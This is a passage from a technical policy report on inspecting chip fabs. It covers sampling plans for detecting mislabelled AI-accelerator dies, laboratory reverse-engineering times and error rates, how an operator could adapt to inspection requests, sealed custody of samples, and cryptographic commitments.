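*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extends the weighting to audits that can stop at any time. The auditor has a suspicion score for each transaction, perhaps from an AI system of unknown accuracy. If the auditor knows how far the scores can be wrong, the scores can set the chance of picking each transaction. Otherwise, the auditor picks transactions by their value and uses the scores only to correct the estimate. The correction shrinks if the scores prove unrelated to the errors. In simulations,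 good scores substantially reduced the number of transactions audited. The error guarantee holds even if the scores are useless.

They also explain why even someone who knows the answer has to choose partly at random. Suppose an oracle knows every error in the accounts and wants to convince an observer while revealing as few items as possible. If the oracle chooses the items by a fixed rule, the observer can always suspect the rest, and will be satisfied only when too little is left unrevealed to matter. A government that receives an inspector's report is in much the same position as the observer.

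The random core seems the better reply for clearing an operator, because it needs no estimate of how good the screen is and both sides can check it easily. Weighting is more useful after an alarm, when governments want to know how many dies the operator mislabelled and the inspector has already delayered many suspicious ones. Weighting works only if the inspector recorded the selection probabilities before each draw, since nobody can reconstruct them reliably afterwards.

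## How long chip laboratories take and how often they err

To choose between these plans, an inspector mainly needs to know how long the laboratory takes to analyse a die and how often it reports a mismatch for an honest one. The examples so far assumed a mismatch rate of up to 2% for honest dies and measured time in turnarounds of unspecified length. There is little public evidence on either point. Most of it comes from chip designs a decade or more behind those in AI data centres, and it covers errors in reading small parts of a die much better than errors in judging whole dies.

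### From the package to the comparison

Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on how to recover a circuit from a finished chip. They describe five steps: preparing the sample, taking images, stitching them together, recognising the wires and transistors, and reconstructing the circuit. The last two steps are hard when nobody knows what the chip should look like. An inspector who has the declared layout can instead compare the stitched images with it.

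If the die is packaged, technicians usually dissolve the package in acid first. They then often cut one die through all its layers to find the material and thickness of each, so they know how to remove it. The cut die can't provide a full image, so an agreement that caps the number of destroyed dies should allow for at least one extra per product.

To delayer the other dies, technicians use liquid chemicals, polishing or beams of ions. They have to keep the surface flat across the whole die and stop before they damage the layer beneath. Patel, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *A Sample Preparation Workflow for Delayering a 45 nm Node*, worked on a chip with 24 layers to expose, of which 11 were metal wiring and ten were the vertical connections between them. (Chipmakers name their manufacturing processes by a length in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer process with finer features.)

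On newer chips it can be easier to start from the back. In *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*, DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025) grind the silicon down to less than 5 microns and remove the rest with a gas that stops at the insulation between the transistors. They then strip the wiring with an argon beam, using ultraviolet light from the surface to tell when a layer has ended. Working from the back exposes the transistor level first, so a laboratory that needs only that level doesn't have to strip the wiring.

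A scanning electron microscope images only a small area at a time, so it photographs each layer as a grid of overlapping tiles, which software stitches into one picture. *CRESS* (2026) reports up to 1,000 tiles per layer.

Most of the imaging time goes into the lowest layers, because their wires are finer and need smaller pixels. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, measured the 14 metal layers of the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. The wires repeat every 32.5 nanometres in the lowest layer and every 4,600 nanometres in the highest. If pixel width is a fixed share of the wire spacing, the lowest four layers take 79% of all the pixels, and the top two take almost none.

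Errors can occur at every step. Karadağ and colleagues note that dust hides parts of the circuit, and that uneven etching either leaves residue or eats through the layer. Residue can also collect charge under the electron beam, which spoils the image. Because mistakes in preparation are irreversible, Karadağ and colleagues conclude that perfect results require several samples of the same chip. An inspector who allots one die to each test has no spare if preparation fails.

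### Four chips in Bochum

The most useful public benchmark is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), in which Puschner, Moos and colleagues compared four chips with their layouts to find deliberate changes. Moos had designed the chips during his doctoral research, so the team had both the finished chips and the layouts. They couldn't alter a finished chip, so Moos made small changes to the layouts, and his colleagues looked for the differences without knowing what or where they were (Ruhr University Bochum, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*).

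Each chip had ten changes. The searchers milled and etched each chip from the back down to the layer that contains the logic cells, which are small standard circuits such as a single logic gate. They imaged only that layer, and software compared every cell with the layout.

| Process | Area imaged | Cells | Imaging | Comparison | Changes found | Cells wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
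| 90 nm | 2.09 mm² | 453,850 | 34 hours | 2 hours | 10 of 10 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 1.85 mm² | 571,060 | 23 hours | 3 hours | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 1.05 mm² | 917,819 | 53 hours | 5 hours | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 0.96 mm² | 1,467,851 | 36 hours | 4 hours | 7 of 10 | 360 |

Imaging took 146 of the 160 hours in the table, which excludes preparation time. The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes and wrongly flagged 517 of about 3.4 million cells. They attributed 161 of the wrong flags to debris or dust. Puschner told the university that a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip. The team expects a clean room and microscopes built for chip imaging to improve the results.

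The software wrongly flagged about 300 cells per million on the oldest chip, 11 on the 65 nm chip, 16 on the 40 nm chip and 245 on the newest, so the rate of false flags does not simply rise as features shrink. The quality of each sample and its images seems to matter at least as much as the manufacturing process, which is encouraging because a laboratory can improve its sample preparation and imaging.

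Better software also helps. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, analysed the same images again and missed none of the planted changes. They wrongly flagged fewer cells on three of the four chips, but not on the 65 nm chip, because bright spots in its images caused errors. But some structures with different functions look alike in such images, so a comparison that finds no differences cannot prove that every part of a die works as declared.

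The three missed changes are a more serious problem for sampling than a speck of dust over an altered cell, because the same misses, like the blind spots of a screen, could recur on every die made from the same masks.

It is hard to say how well these results apply to current AI chips. Karadağ and colleagues found that published research deals mostly with processes from 180 to 28 nm, which manufacturers introduced between 1999 and 2010. They found only four papers on the fin-shaped transistors that followed and none on the newest type. Commercial laboratories are further ahead, but they publish less about their errors.

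### From one square millimetre to a whole die

The largest AI dies measure roughly 800 mm². At the 28 nm chip's rate of 37 hours per square millimetre, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years, to image one layer of one such die. It would need 99 years to image one layer of each of the 29 dies in the running example. The smaller Kirin 9030, at about 140 mm², would take seven months per layer.

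A chip made on a newer process could take much longer to image. If each pixel covers one nanometre and takes two microseconds, a square millimetre takes 23 days and an 800 mm² die takes about 50 years. Better equipment would shorten this considerably, since some microscopes scan with dozens of beams at once. A laboratory can also divide the tiles of a layer among several machines, but only if it finds a way to cut up the die or has several copies. Checking every cell of 29 large dies would still be a huge effort.

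Laboratories can also avoid using fine pixels everywhere. *EVHA* (2022) describes scanning a large area just finely enough to find the features of interest, then imaging only those in detail. This works well if the laboratory is looking for something known, such as a particular circuit, but it is a weaker safeguard if the operator could have made a change anywhere on the die, because a change too small for the coarse scan to show would never be imaged in detail.

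### Identifying a product takes far fewer images

An inspector who suspects that the operator has declared AI accelerators as phone processors does not need to check every cell, because the two products differ almost everywhere. At one pixel per micron, an image of an 800 mm² die has 800 million pixels, and an ordinary camera on a microscope can capture it in a few dozen shots. At one pixel per nanometre, the image would have a million times as many pixels.

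According to *CRESS*, a laboratory can photograph the die as soon as it has removed the package. A cross-section then reveals the manufacturing process, which a database of known processes may identify. None of this requires delayering. Infrared screening could provide a coarser picture without destroying the die. *In-Situ Thickness Measurement of Die Silicon Using Voltage Imaging for Hardware Assurance* (2023) similarly distinguishes full reverse engineering from faster methods, which can authenticate a chip but do not reveal everything it does.

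The Kirin 9030 report shows how much a few images can reveal. From a picture of the die, Ahmad and Wagner identified the processor cores, the graphics and AI units and the memory blocks, and compared the area of each with the previous model. They measured the transistors and wires from cross-section images, most of which were less than five microns wide. They also identified the Samsung part number of the memory dies in one version of the phone.

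Ahmad and Wagner knew which phone the chip came from and had a picture of its predecessor. An inspector would have the declared layout, which is better. But quick methods can still mislead. Ahmad and Wagner meant one of their cuts to pass through the graphics logic, and the result looked like an unusual type of logic cell until chemical analysis showed that the cut had landed on the memory next to it. A laboratory that relied on that image alone might have reported a mismatch for a die that matched its declared layout.

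Detecting subtler cheating takes more than a photograph. If the operator disconnected a wire in a circuit that logs the chip's work, the laboratory would have to image that circuit's wiring, which the Bochum team did not attempt. Suppose the circuit covers 1 mm² of a chip with the same metal layers as the Kirin 9030, and the lowest layer takes 37 hours to image. All 14 metal layers would then take about 140 hours, or nearly six days, of microscope time per die. This estimate leaves out the vertical connections, but imaging a few dozen dies is at least feasible.

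### Who can do the work, and at what cost

Very few organisations do this kind of analysis commercially. TechInsights is the established firm. SemiAnalysis, which publishes research on the chip industry, spent about a year and a half building a competing laboratory in Hillsboro, Oregon, and published the laboratory's first public report, on the Kirin 9030, in June 2026. James (2026) covered the laboratory's opening in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*. Ahmad and Wagner write that TechInsights had almost no credible competition for decades, but they are describing a rival and are hardly neutral.

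A treaty would need laboratories that all its parties trust, and some governments might not accept a private company in another party's territory. An organisation that can hire the specialists could evidently build new laboratories within a couple of years.

Karadağ and colleagues put the cost of preparation and imaging equipment at several million dollars. Neither commercial laboratory seems to publish a price per die, but a rough estimate is possible. If a $3 million set of equipment runs for 40,000 hours before it needs replacing, each hour costs $75 before wages. At the 28 nm rate, one square millimetre then costs about $2,800, and one layer of an 800 mm² die more than $2 million. Laboratory cost therefore depends far more on what the inspector wants to find out than on whether the plan uses 29 dies or 55.

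TechInsights' best-known contribution to enforcing chip rules, its 2024 teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910B, required no sampling plan. The Ascend 910B is an AI accelerator that combines several chips. The Japan Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that one of those chips came from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which raised the possibility of a breach of US export restrictions. TechInsights told TSMC before publishing its findings, and TSMC notified the US Commerce Department.

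This case suggests that laboratories can recognise who made a chip, even when the answer is unexpected. One product was enough to show that TSMC's chips had reached Huawei, but not how many had. A fab inspector has the harder task of clearing an operator when tests find nothing wrong, and the number of dies tested matters for that.

### How long is a turnaround?

There appears to be no public record, with dates, of how long a laboratory took to identify a chip. TechInsights (2025) announced on 25 August 2025 that it had received the Ascend 910C, the 910B's successor, and completed its initial analyses, but it did not say when the chip arrived. TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025), published on 18 December 2025, identified the phone's processor and the SMIC process used to make it. The company's detailed study of the process, *HiSilicon Kirin 9030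 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026), followed 12 weeks later. The gap between these publication dates is consistent with identification being much quicker than full analysis, but it does not show how long either took.

*Chiplets may have to prove themselves for secure operation* (Edwards, 2021) reports that Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida told a seminar that backside imaging of a chip and comparison with its layout took about 30 hours, which he hoped to reduce to ten. The figure deserves some caution because Edwards does not give the size of the chip and Tehranipoor had founded a company that worked on the technique. It is, however, close to the 40 hours of imaging and comparison for the 28 nm chip in Bochum.

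A turnaround also includes transport, preparation, waiting for a free machine and writing the report. Two weeks seems a reasonable guess for identifying a product, but it is only a guess. Here is the one-at-a-time row of the earlier rounds table, for the 29-die plan with a laboratory that never errs, converted into calendar time:

| Length of one turnaround | Honest operator (29 turnarounds) | 10% mislabelled (9.5 turnarounds on average) |
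|---|---|---|
| 30 hours | 36 days | 12 days |
| Two weeks | 58 weeks | 19 weeks |

If the inspector sends 29 dies one at a time and each takes two weeks, an honest operator would wait more than a year for clearance. Sending them all at once would cut the wait to two weeks, but only if the laboratory can work on them all together. If it has one microscope that spends 30 hours on each die, the 29 dies take 36 days however the inspector sends them. An inspector should therefore ask a laboratory how long one die takes from arrival to report and how many dies it can finish in a month. Batches save a lot of time when most of the turnaround is transport, preparation and paperwork, and much less when the microscope is the bottleneck.

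### From a flagged cell to a flagged die

The Bochum figures are for wrongly flagged cells, but the inspector's plan depends on how often whole dies are wrongly flagged. Each of the four chips had at least six wrongly flagged cells, so a laboratory that reported a mismatch whenever its software flagged a cell would have reported one for every chip, an innocent mismatch rate of 100%.

If the inspector only wants to know whether the die is the declared product, the laboratory can avoid this problem by reporting a mismatch only when more than, say, 1% of cells disagree with the layout. A different product would disagree nearly everywhere, while the software wrongly flagged only 0.03% of cells on even the worst chip. With that threshold, dust would almost never cause an innocent mismatch. The remaining errors would probably come from ordinary mistakes, such as swapped samples, the wrong version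 of the layout or software that failed to line up the images. Nobody seems to have measured how often these happen, so the 2% in the examples remains an assumption.

Small alterations are much harder to check for, because a few altered cells can matter and the laboratory can't ignore small numbers of flags. At the 28 nm rate, an 800 mm² die would have about 300,000 wrongly flagged cells. If the laboratory looked at each of them again, it would have to get no more than about one in 15 million of these second looks wrong to keep the innocent mismatch rate for the whole die at 2%. At one minute per flag, the work would take 208 days without a break. A full check for small alterations is therefore unrealistic on a large die unless the laboratory reduces the number of flags enormously, and an inspector would do better to concentrate on a few critical circuits.

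### Examining flagged dies again

So far, an innocent mismatch has counted against the operator as soon as the laboratory reports it. The laboratory could instead re-examine each flagged die before reporting anything. This may remove most innocent mismatches, and so remove the need for a plan that tolerates them.

The simplest way to check for an error is to image the same die again. If dust covers a cell, the laboratory can clean the surface and take another image, but only while the layer is still there. It should compare each layer with the layout before removing it, because afterward only the stored images remain.

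The laboratory can also delayer a second die from the same wafer. Dust and preparation damage will usually fall in different places on the two dies, while an alteration in the masks will appear in the same place on both. If the software wrongly flags 360 of 1.47 million cells at random on each of two small chips, the expected number of cells flagged on both is 0.09. For two 800 mm² dies it would be about 73, so the inspector would need a third die, which would reduce the expected number flagged on all three to about 0.02.

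This is probably too optimistic, because the flags are not all random. In Bochum, dust and debris explained fewer than a third of them. If the software tends to misread a particular type of cell, it may flag the same places on every sibling chip, and the laboratory would need sharper images or better software to rule those flags out.

Suppose again that 2% of correctly labelled dies mismatch at first. The 29-die plan now clears an operator only if no mismatch remains after re-examination. Its miss probability does not change, provided that re-examination never clears a mislabelled die.

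| Innocent mismatches that re-examination removes | Innocent mismatch rate afterwards | Honest operators who face an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 44% |
| 50% | 1% | 25% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| 99% | 0.02% | 0.6% |

Re-examination has to remove about 91% of innocent mismatches to keep the false-alarm probability at 5%. If it does, the inspector again needs only 29 tests, whereas Wald's rule takes an average of 52 for an honest operator, by his approximation. An honest operator's 29 dies produce an average of 0.58 innocent mismatches, so examining one sibling die for each mismatch brings the average total to fewer than 30 dies. About 56% of honest operators have no flagged dies and wait only one turnaround.

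The comparison slightly favours re-examination because Wald's rule was set to detect a mislabelled fraction of about 8.2%, not 10%. A plan without tolerance needs 36 dies to detect that fraction, or just under 37 with the siblings, which is still well below 52. An honest operator would wait about 1.5 turnarounds on average if every sibling took a full turnaround.

The saving disappears if re-examination clears too many mislabelled dies. If it clears half of them, the inspector needs 59 tests instead of 29. The rule must therefore limit how many times a die can be re-examined. Suppose each examination has a 90% chance of detecting a mislabelled die, and the laboratory re-examines a flagged die up to three times and accepts the first clean result. It would clear 27% of mislabelled dies, and the plan would need 40 tests.

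A sibling must also come from the same wafer as the first die. If the operator replaced individual dies after cutting the wafer, the other dies from that wafer could be correctly labelled, and a clean sibling would wrongly clear a mislabelled die. The inspector should use siblings to explain only small local differences, never a die that looks like another product. It is safest to collect the sibling with the first die, before either side knows whether anyone will need it.

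Some innocent mismatches will remain however many dies of the same product the laboratory examines. If the operator sent the inspector an outdated layout by mistake, every die of that product will disagree with it in the same places. The laboratory cannot resolve this with a microscope, so the operator would have to produce the correct layout and show that it existed before the inspection, perhaps by having deposited a sealed copy of each version when production began.

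The parties could test the whole procedure before relying on it. A laboratory would have to resolve 33 out of 33 innocent mismatches correctly to show with 95% confidence that re-examination removes at least 91% of them. If 2% of honest dies produced mismatches, the laboratory would have to delayer about 1,650 to find that many, so deliberately contaminating or damaging 33 dies in ways that resemble ordinary accidents would be more practical. The laboratory would also have to catch 29 out of 29 altered dies to show with the same confidence that it wrongly clears no more than 10% of them. An examiner could use the Bochum team's method for this test, secretly changing the layout and giving the laboratory an honest die, so that nobody has to manufacture an altered chip.

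## What a fab operator learns from the order of requests

The calculations so far assume that the stock stays the same until the inspector has drawn the last die. But if the inspector collects dies over several visits, the operator sees each request and has time to react. Suppose an operator has mislabelled 10% of the stock. If the inspector takes ten dies on the first visit and the operator then removes the mislabelled ones, the chance of detection falls from 95% to 65%. The inspector can prevent this by collecting every die on the first day and deciding later how many to open.

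### What each request gives away

Requests can show which products the inspector suspects. In the steered plan, the inspector tests 15 dies from group A and then 14 from group B. If the operator has put all the mislabelled dies in B, and they make up 20% of that group, 14 random dies from B would catch at least one 96% of the time. But if the first visit covers only A, the operator can remove them before the second, and the chance of detection falls to zero.

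A narrowly targeted request may also expose an informant. Baker studied four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, and found that in three of them the IAEA acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. An agency may hesitate to share a tip if the inspector's next request will reveal its source.

The operator can also infer from continued requests how the results are going. In the 29-die plan that stops at the first mismatch, another request means that every die so far has matched, so an operator who is cheating learns that the laboratory has not detected it. Under Wald's rule with the limits used earlier, an operator with no mismatches passes at test 35 and an operator with one passes at test 55. A request for a 36th die therefore means at least one mismatch, and a request for a 56th means at least two. In the plan with two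 rounds of 50, a second request means that the laboratory found two or three mismatches in the first round.

Finally, the operator learns how long it has before the next visit. An inspector who waits for results before asking for more dies can't return until the laboratory has reported. If the turnaround is two weeks, the operator has about two weeks after each visit to rearrange the stock.

### When mislabelled dies leave between visits

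Suppose the inspector follows the 29-die plan in batches of 10, 10 and 9, and the laboratory never errs. The first batch contains at least one mislabelled die with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If it contains none and the operator then ships the mislabelled dies out, the other 19 dies will all match. The inspector records 29 matches and believes the miss probability is 4.7%, when it is 35%. Testing another thousand dies wouldn't help, because no mislabelled dies would be left in the stock.

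| Dies collected before the mislabelled ones leave | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 15 | 79% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 29 | 95% |

An inspector who collects one die per visit is worst off, with a 10% chance of catching the operator.

The operator can do this without any hint about the results. Finished wafers leave a fab all the time, and a cheating operator would want to send the mislabelled ones to a secret data centre anyway. Monitoring the fab's exits, as Baker suggests, would reveal undeclared shipments, but a crate of accelerators declared as phone processors might well get through.

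Hints help a cheat who would rather not move the dies unless necessary. In the two-round plan, about 22% of cheats with a 10% mismatch rate receive a second request. If they all respond by removing the mislabelled dies, their mismatch rate in the second round falls to the 2% that laboratory errors cause, and the overall miss probability rises from 4.7% to 21%.

A better statistical test can't fix this. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2025) describes a test whose error limits hold even if an adversary adapts to every past observation, provided the adversary chooses from a set of distributions fixed in advance. An operator who can remove every mislabelled die can make the remaining stock identical to an honest one, so no test can distinguish the two.

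### The price of hiding what the tester has learned

Mathematicians have studied how much extra testing it takes to keep an observer from learning the results. *Private Sequential Learning* (Tsitsiklis, Xu and Xu, 2018) models a learner who searches for a number between 0 and 1 by asking whether it lies above or below a chosen point. An adversary sees the questions but not the answers. The more each question depends on earlier answers, the more easily the adversary can infer them.

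An inspector would face a similar problem after an alarm. Suppose the operator made 1,024 lots in sequence and switched masks at some point, and the inspector wants to find the first mislabelled lot. Halving the range each time takes ten lots, but the operator would see the requests close in on the switch. Although the operator already knows when it switched masks, it would learn from this pattern that the laboratory can recognise the alteration.

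At the other extreme, the inspector could request a die from all 1,024 lots and reveal nothing. Tsitsiklis and his co-authors give a strategy between the two that lets the learner find the number to the same precision with at most 27 questions, while the adversary has at most a one-in-ten chance of guessing it to within 5% of the range. *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping* (Xu, Xu and Yang, 2019) adds that if every value is equally likely at the start, the learner needs secrecy most near the end of the search, so the early questions can be direct and most of the decoys should come once the learner has narrowed the range.

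A second line of research studies eavesdroppers who collect their own data. In the model in *Evasive Active Hypothesis Testing* (Chang and Bloch, 2021), every test gives the tester one noisy observation and the eavesdropper another. The paper compares how fast their error probabilities fall as the tester demands more certainty. If the eavesdropper's falls at half the rate of the tester's, then a tester who cuts the chance of error from 1% to 0.01% also cuts the eavesdropper's from roughly 10% to 1%. To keep the eavesdropper's rate low relative to the tester's, the tester should favour tests that are much more informative to the tester than to the eavesdropper. A tester who ignores the eavesdropper generally reveals more.

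Stamatelis, Kanatas and colleagues (2024) simulated such a choice with wireless sensors in *Single- and Multi-Agent Private Active Sensing*. The most accurate way to read a sensor is wrong 12.5% of the time for both the tester and the eavesdropper. Another way is wrong 20% of the time for the tester and 40% for the eavesdropper. Switching to the second reduces the information in each reading, measured by the information number that Chernoff's rule uses, by 43% for the tester and 94% for the eavesdropper. In the simulations, Chernoff's rule, which ignores the eavesdropper, broke the secrecy limits. Policies trained to respect the limits did so. They generally needed a few more readings, but the best of them still finished sooner than Chernoff's rule.

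These results apply only loosely to fabs. Chang and Bloch assume that the eavesdropper can't learn anything from the sequence of tests, and they concede that this assumption is "not completely innocent". A fab operator, by contrast, sees the requests but no laboratory data. The model of Tsitsiklis and his co-authors is closer, but it gives every question the same weight. In a fab inspection, collecting a die is cheap and analysing it is expensive, so an inspector can make many requests if most of the dies are never analysed.

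### Collecting everything on the first day

On the first visit, the inspector names 29 random identifiers, takes those dies away and seals them. The operator can then ship any of the remaining dies, because the sample already reflects the stock as it stood that day. The laboratory opens the sampled dies one at a time or in batches, in a random order that the operator doesn't know, and stops when the plan allows.

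This restores the 95% chance of detection and keeps the savings in laboratory work. If 10% of the stock is mislabelled, the laboratory still opens an average of only 9.5 dies if it works one at a time, or 14.6 if it works in three batches. An inspector who suspects group A can collect dies from both groups and open A's first without revealing the suspicion to the operator. If a whistleblower has pointed to a particular die, the inspector can collect it with the rest, as long as they count its result separately from the random sample.

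The operator has to hand over the largest number of dies that the plan might need:

| Plan | Dies collected | Average dies analysed, honest / cheat | Average dies left sealed, honest operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 dies, no laboratory errors | 29 | 29 / 9.5 | 0 |
| Fixed plan of 89 | 89 | 89 / 89 | 0 |
| Two rounds of 50 | 100 | 62 / 61 | 38 |
| Wald's rule, capped at 124 | 124 | 54 / 38 | 70 |

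The last three plans tolerate a 2% rate of innocent mismatches. In a rough calculation, Baker assumed a price of $1,000 per chip. At the earlier estimates of 140 microscope hours for a 1 mm² circuit and $75 an hour before wages, one analysis costs about $10,500. At those prices, the fixed plan of 89 costs about $1.02 million in dies and analyses. The capped version of Wald's rule costs an average of about $690,000 for an honest operator, even if the inspector never returns a die. It takes 35 more dies than the fixed plan but analyzes about 35 fewer on average, so it is cheaper whenever a die costs less than an analysis.

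This assumes that the operator has already cut the wafers into dies. In a large stock, 29 random dies will usually come from 29 different wafers. If those wafers are still whole, the inspector may have to take all of them. At 60 large dies per wafer, that is 1,740 dies, worth $1.74 million at Baker's price, so collecting the sample after cutting is much cheaper.

Storage costs little, since 124 dies fit in a small safe, but custody is harder. The inspector will worry that the operator might swap the unopened dies for unaltered ones, and the operator that someone might plant an altered die. Each side can put its own seal on the safe so that neither can open it alone. Seals are common in arms control, and Baker reports that the IAEA verified 25,000 in 2019 and 2020. A camera could also record the safe, but an operator with a live feed could count the dies as they left for the laboratory, so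 the recording should stay locked until the verdict.

The parties should also limit how long the dies stay in the safe. If the laboratory analyzed all 124 one at a time, at two weeks each, the last result would arrive after nearly five years. With two rounds of 50, the safe would be empty or the inspection over within four weeks.

### What the operator can still learn

Even when every die is in the safe, the operator can learn something from the date of the verdict. In the two-round plan, clearance after one turnaround means the laboratory found at most one mismatch, while clearance after two means it found between two and four mismatches. An operator that cheated and passed can therefore tell how close it came to being caught and adjust before the next inspection.

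The parties can prevent this by agreeing on a fixed reporting date. If the inspector always reports after two turnarounds, an honest operator waits four weeks instead of an average of two and a half. But this also delays alarms. The IAEA has a target detection time for each category of nuclear material and uses these targets to decide how often to inspect, as *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains. A chip agreement could base its target on how quickly an operator could install diverted chips in a data centre. If the reporting date falls later than that target, the inspector should probably announce alarms at once and hold back only clearances. An operator that heard nothing would then know there had been no alarm yet, but could no longer change the sample.

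The operator can also learn from the number of dies used. Under Wald's rule with a cap of 124, an operator who gets 89 dies back knows that the test stopped after 35 and that none of them mismatched. If 69 come back, there was one mismatch. A cheat could alter a few dies and use the count as a clue to whether the laboratory had noticed. The simplest remedy is to destroy all 124 dies whatever the result, but at Baker's price the dies destroyed unopened would cost an honest operator about $70,000 on average. The inspector could instead return the leftovers from ten inspections together, so that the operator learns only the total.

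Over many inspections, the operator may also notice when inspectors tend to come and which products they sample. Baker's random, short-notice visits would hide the timing. Inspectors can hide their choice of products by taking the same number of dies from every declared product on every visit and opening only the ones they need to examine. With five products and 29 dies from each, they would collect 145 dies per visit.

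Research on covert testing suggests that slipping an occasional special request in among routine ones works poorly, though it would be cheaper. *Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection* (2026) studies a tester whose probes can pass for innocent signals, and notes that an observer would otherwise detect them with certainty. Even when probes can pass as noise, the number that stay hidden grows only with the square root of the time available, a law that Chang and Bloch (2023) build on in *Covert Online Decision Making*. An inspector with four times as many visits could hide only about twice as many special requests. Identical requests on every visit avoid this limit because they give the operator no difference to detect.

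### Keeping the stock in place

The inspector could leave the dies at the fab and forbid the operator to move any until the tests are over. This also preserves the 95% chance of detection, if the inspector can enforce it, but it costs far more than a safe. If tying up money costs 10% a year, freezing a stock of 100,000 dies worth $1,000 each for two weeks costs about $385,000. Freezing it long enough to test 29 dies one at a time, at two weeks each, costs about $11 million, and the chips also lose value as newer ones appear.

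The advantage of a freeze over sealed collection is that if the laboratory finds a mismatch, the rest of the mislabelled dies are still at the fab and not in a secret data centre. The two measures can work together, with a short freeze until the first results and a sealed sample for any later tests.

Baker suggests a minimum holding period for a slightly different purpose. Data centres and storage facilities would have to keep chips for some time before shipping them on, so that an operator couldn't always claim to have just shipped the chips an inspector asked to see. Baker compares this to the IAEA's "mailbox declarations", which an operator files before knowing whether an inspector will come.

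A fab could use the same rule to expose more lots to surprise visits. If inspectors come four times a year in random weeks, the chance that a lot is there for at least one visit rises from 7.5% if it stays at the fab for one week to 68% if it stays for 13 weeks. Nuclear inspectors have considered which plants suit this approach. *Some remarks relating to Short Notice Random Inspection* (1991) takes an earlier analysis of a centrifuge enrichment plant and discusses how the necessary conditions change when a plant operates differently.

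### Committing to an order beforehand

A cryptographic commitment lets the inspector fix the order of the tests in advance without revealing it. The inspector runs the order and a long random number through a hash function, a standard program that turns any text into a short code. The operator receives only the code. In practice, nobody can work back from the code to the order, or find a different order that produces the same code. After the verdict, the inspector reveals the order and the random number, and the operator runs them through the same program to check that the codes match.

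The parties can use a similar method to choose the sample, so that neither has to trust the other to pick at random:

1. The operator declares the full list of identifiers, much as election auditors fix the list of ballots before the draw.
2. The inspector chooses a secret number and gives the operator its hash.
3. The operator announces a number of its own.
4. An agreed program combines the two numbers to select the 29 dies and the order in which the laboratory will open them.
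5. The inspector announces the 29 identifiers in numerical order, which hides the testing order, and reveals the secret number after the verdict.

Neither side can control the outcome, because the inspector commits to a secret number before hearing the operator's number, and the operator doesn't know the secret number when giving its own. In a steered plan, where later choices depend on earlier results, the inspector can commit to the rule for choosing instead of a complete order.

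Commitments mainly protect an honest operator from an inspector who picks dies unfairly. They do little for the inspector if the dies are still in the operator's stock, because a cheating operator can remove every mislabelled die without knowing which ones the inspector will ask for. The chance of detection therefore stays at 65% after a first visit for ten dies.

### Planting altered chips

The inspector also depends on the laboratory to open every die. If a laboratory opened only half of them and reported a match for the rest, the 29-die plan would have a 77% chance of catching an operator with 10% of its chips mislabelled, instead of 95%, and nobody could tell from the reports. The inspector can check for this by hiding five altered chips among the dies, because that laboratory would have only a 3% chance of opening and flagging all five.

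*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes on the forum of Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation, sketches a protocol in which the manufacturer registers a batch of chips on a public ledger. The manufacturer deliberately modifies some of these chips and registers a commitment to the list of modified ones. Random numbers from a public source determine which chips are analysed. The manufacturer reveals the list only after the verifiers publish their results. Whistleblowers who put down a deposit may also suggest chips for analysis.

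The participants didn't arrive at a complete protocol and left two disputes open. If a verifier fails to flag a chip on the list, the verifier may have skipped the work, or the manufacturer may never have altered the chip. If a verifier flags a chip that isn't on the list, the verifier may have found cheating or made a false claim. One suggestion in the notes is to conduct the analysis in public, like some vote recounts. For a fab, this would expose both the design and the order of the tests.

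The inspector could settle some of these cases more discreetly by keeping a sealed second chip with the same alteration as each planted chip. If the first laboratory missed the alteration, the inspector could give the second chip to another laboratory. If a laboratory flagged a chip that wasn't planted, the result would go through the same re-examination as any other mismatch.

The manufacturer's role is a more serious weakness, as acknowledged in the workshop notes. An operator who makes the altered chips knows what the laboratory will look for and gains an excuse to produce them. Using honest dies with secretly altered layout files, as in the Bochum experiment, seems safer. Each die would need its own file and a code number, so that the laboratory couldn't tell which files the inspector had changed. The inspector should commit to the list of these dies beforehand, so that no one can later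 treat a planted mismatch as evidence against the operator.

### The operator's defence

This secrecy makes it harder for an honest operator to defend itself. A government facing an alarm will want to know which dies didn't match, whether anyone tampered with them and whether the inspector followed the agreed rule. On the reporting date, the inspector can reveal the testing order, the custody records and the images of the mismatched parts. The operator needs these to contest the finding, but they also show what the laboratory can see. Limiting the disclosure to the disputed dies would reveal less about the laboratory's capabilities.

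The operator also needs proof that the images show its own die. According to the workshop notes, a chip may derive its identity from secrets stored inside it, which no longer work once the laboratory has partly destroyed the chip. The notes suggest watermarking the hardware but say the idea needs more work. A fab inspector could attach each die to a numbered carrier with both sides present and include the number in every image.

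On the first visit, the inspector could take a second die from each sampled wafer and seal it separately for the operator's use. The 29-die plan would then require 58 dies. If the laboratory reported a mismatch, the operator could send the second die from that wafer to another laboratory that the parties had approved in advance. If that laboratory found no mismatch, the result would support a claim that damage or dirt caused the first one, but it wouldn't rule out a swapped die.

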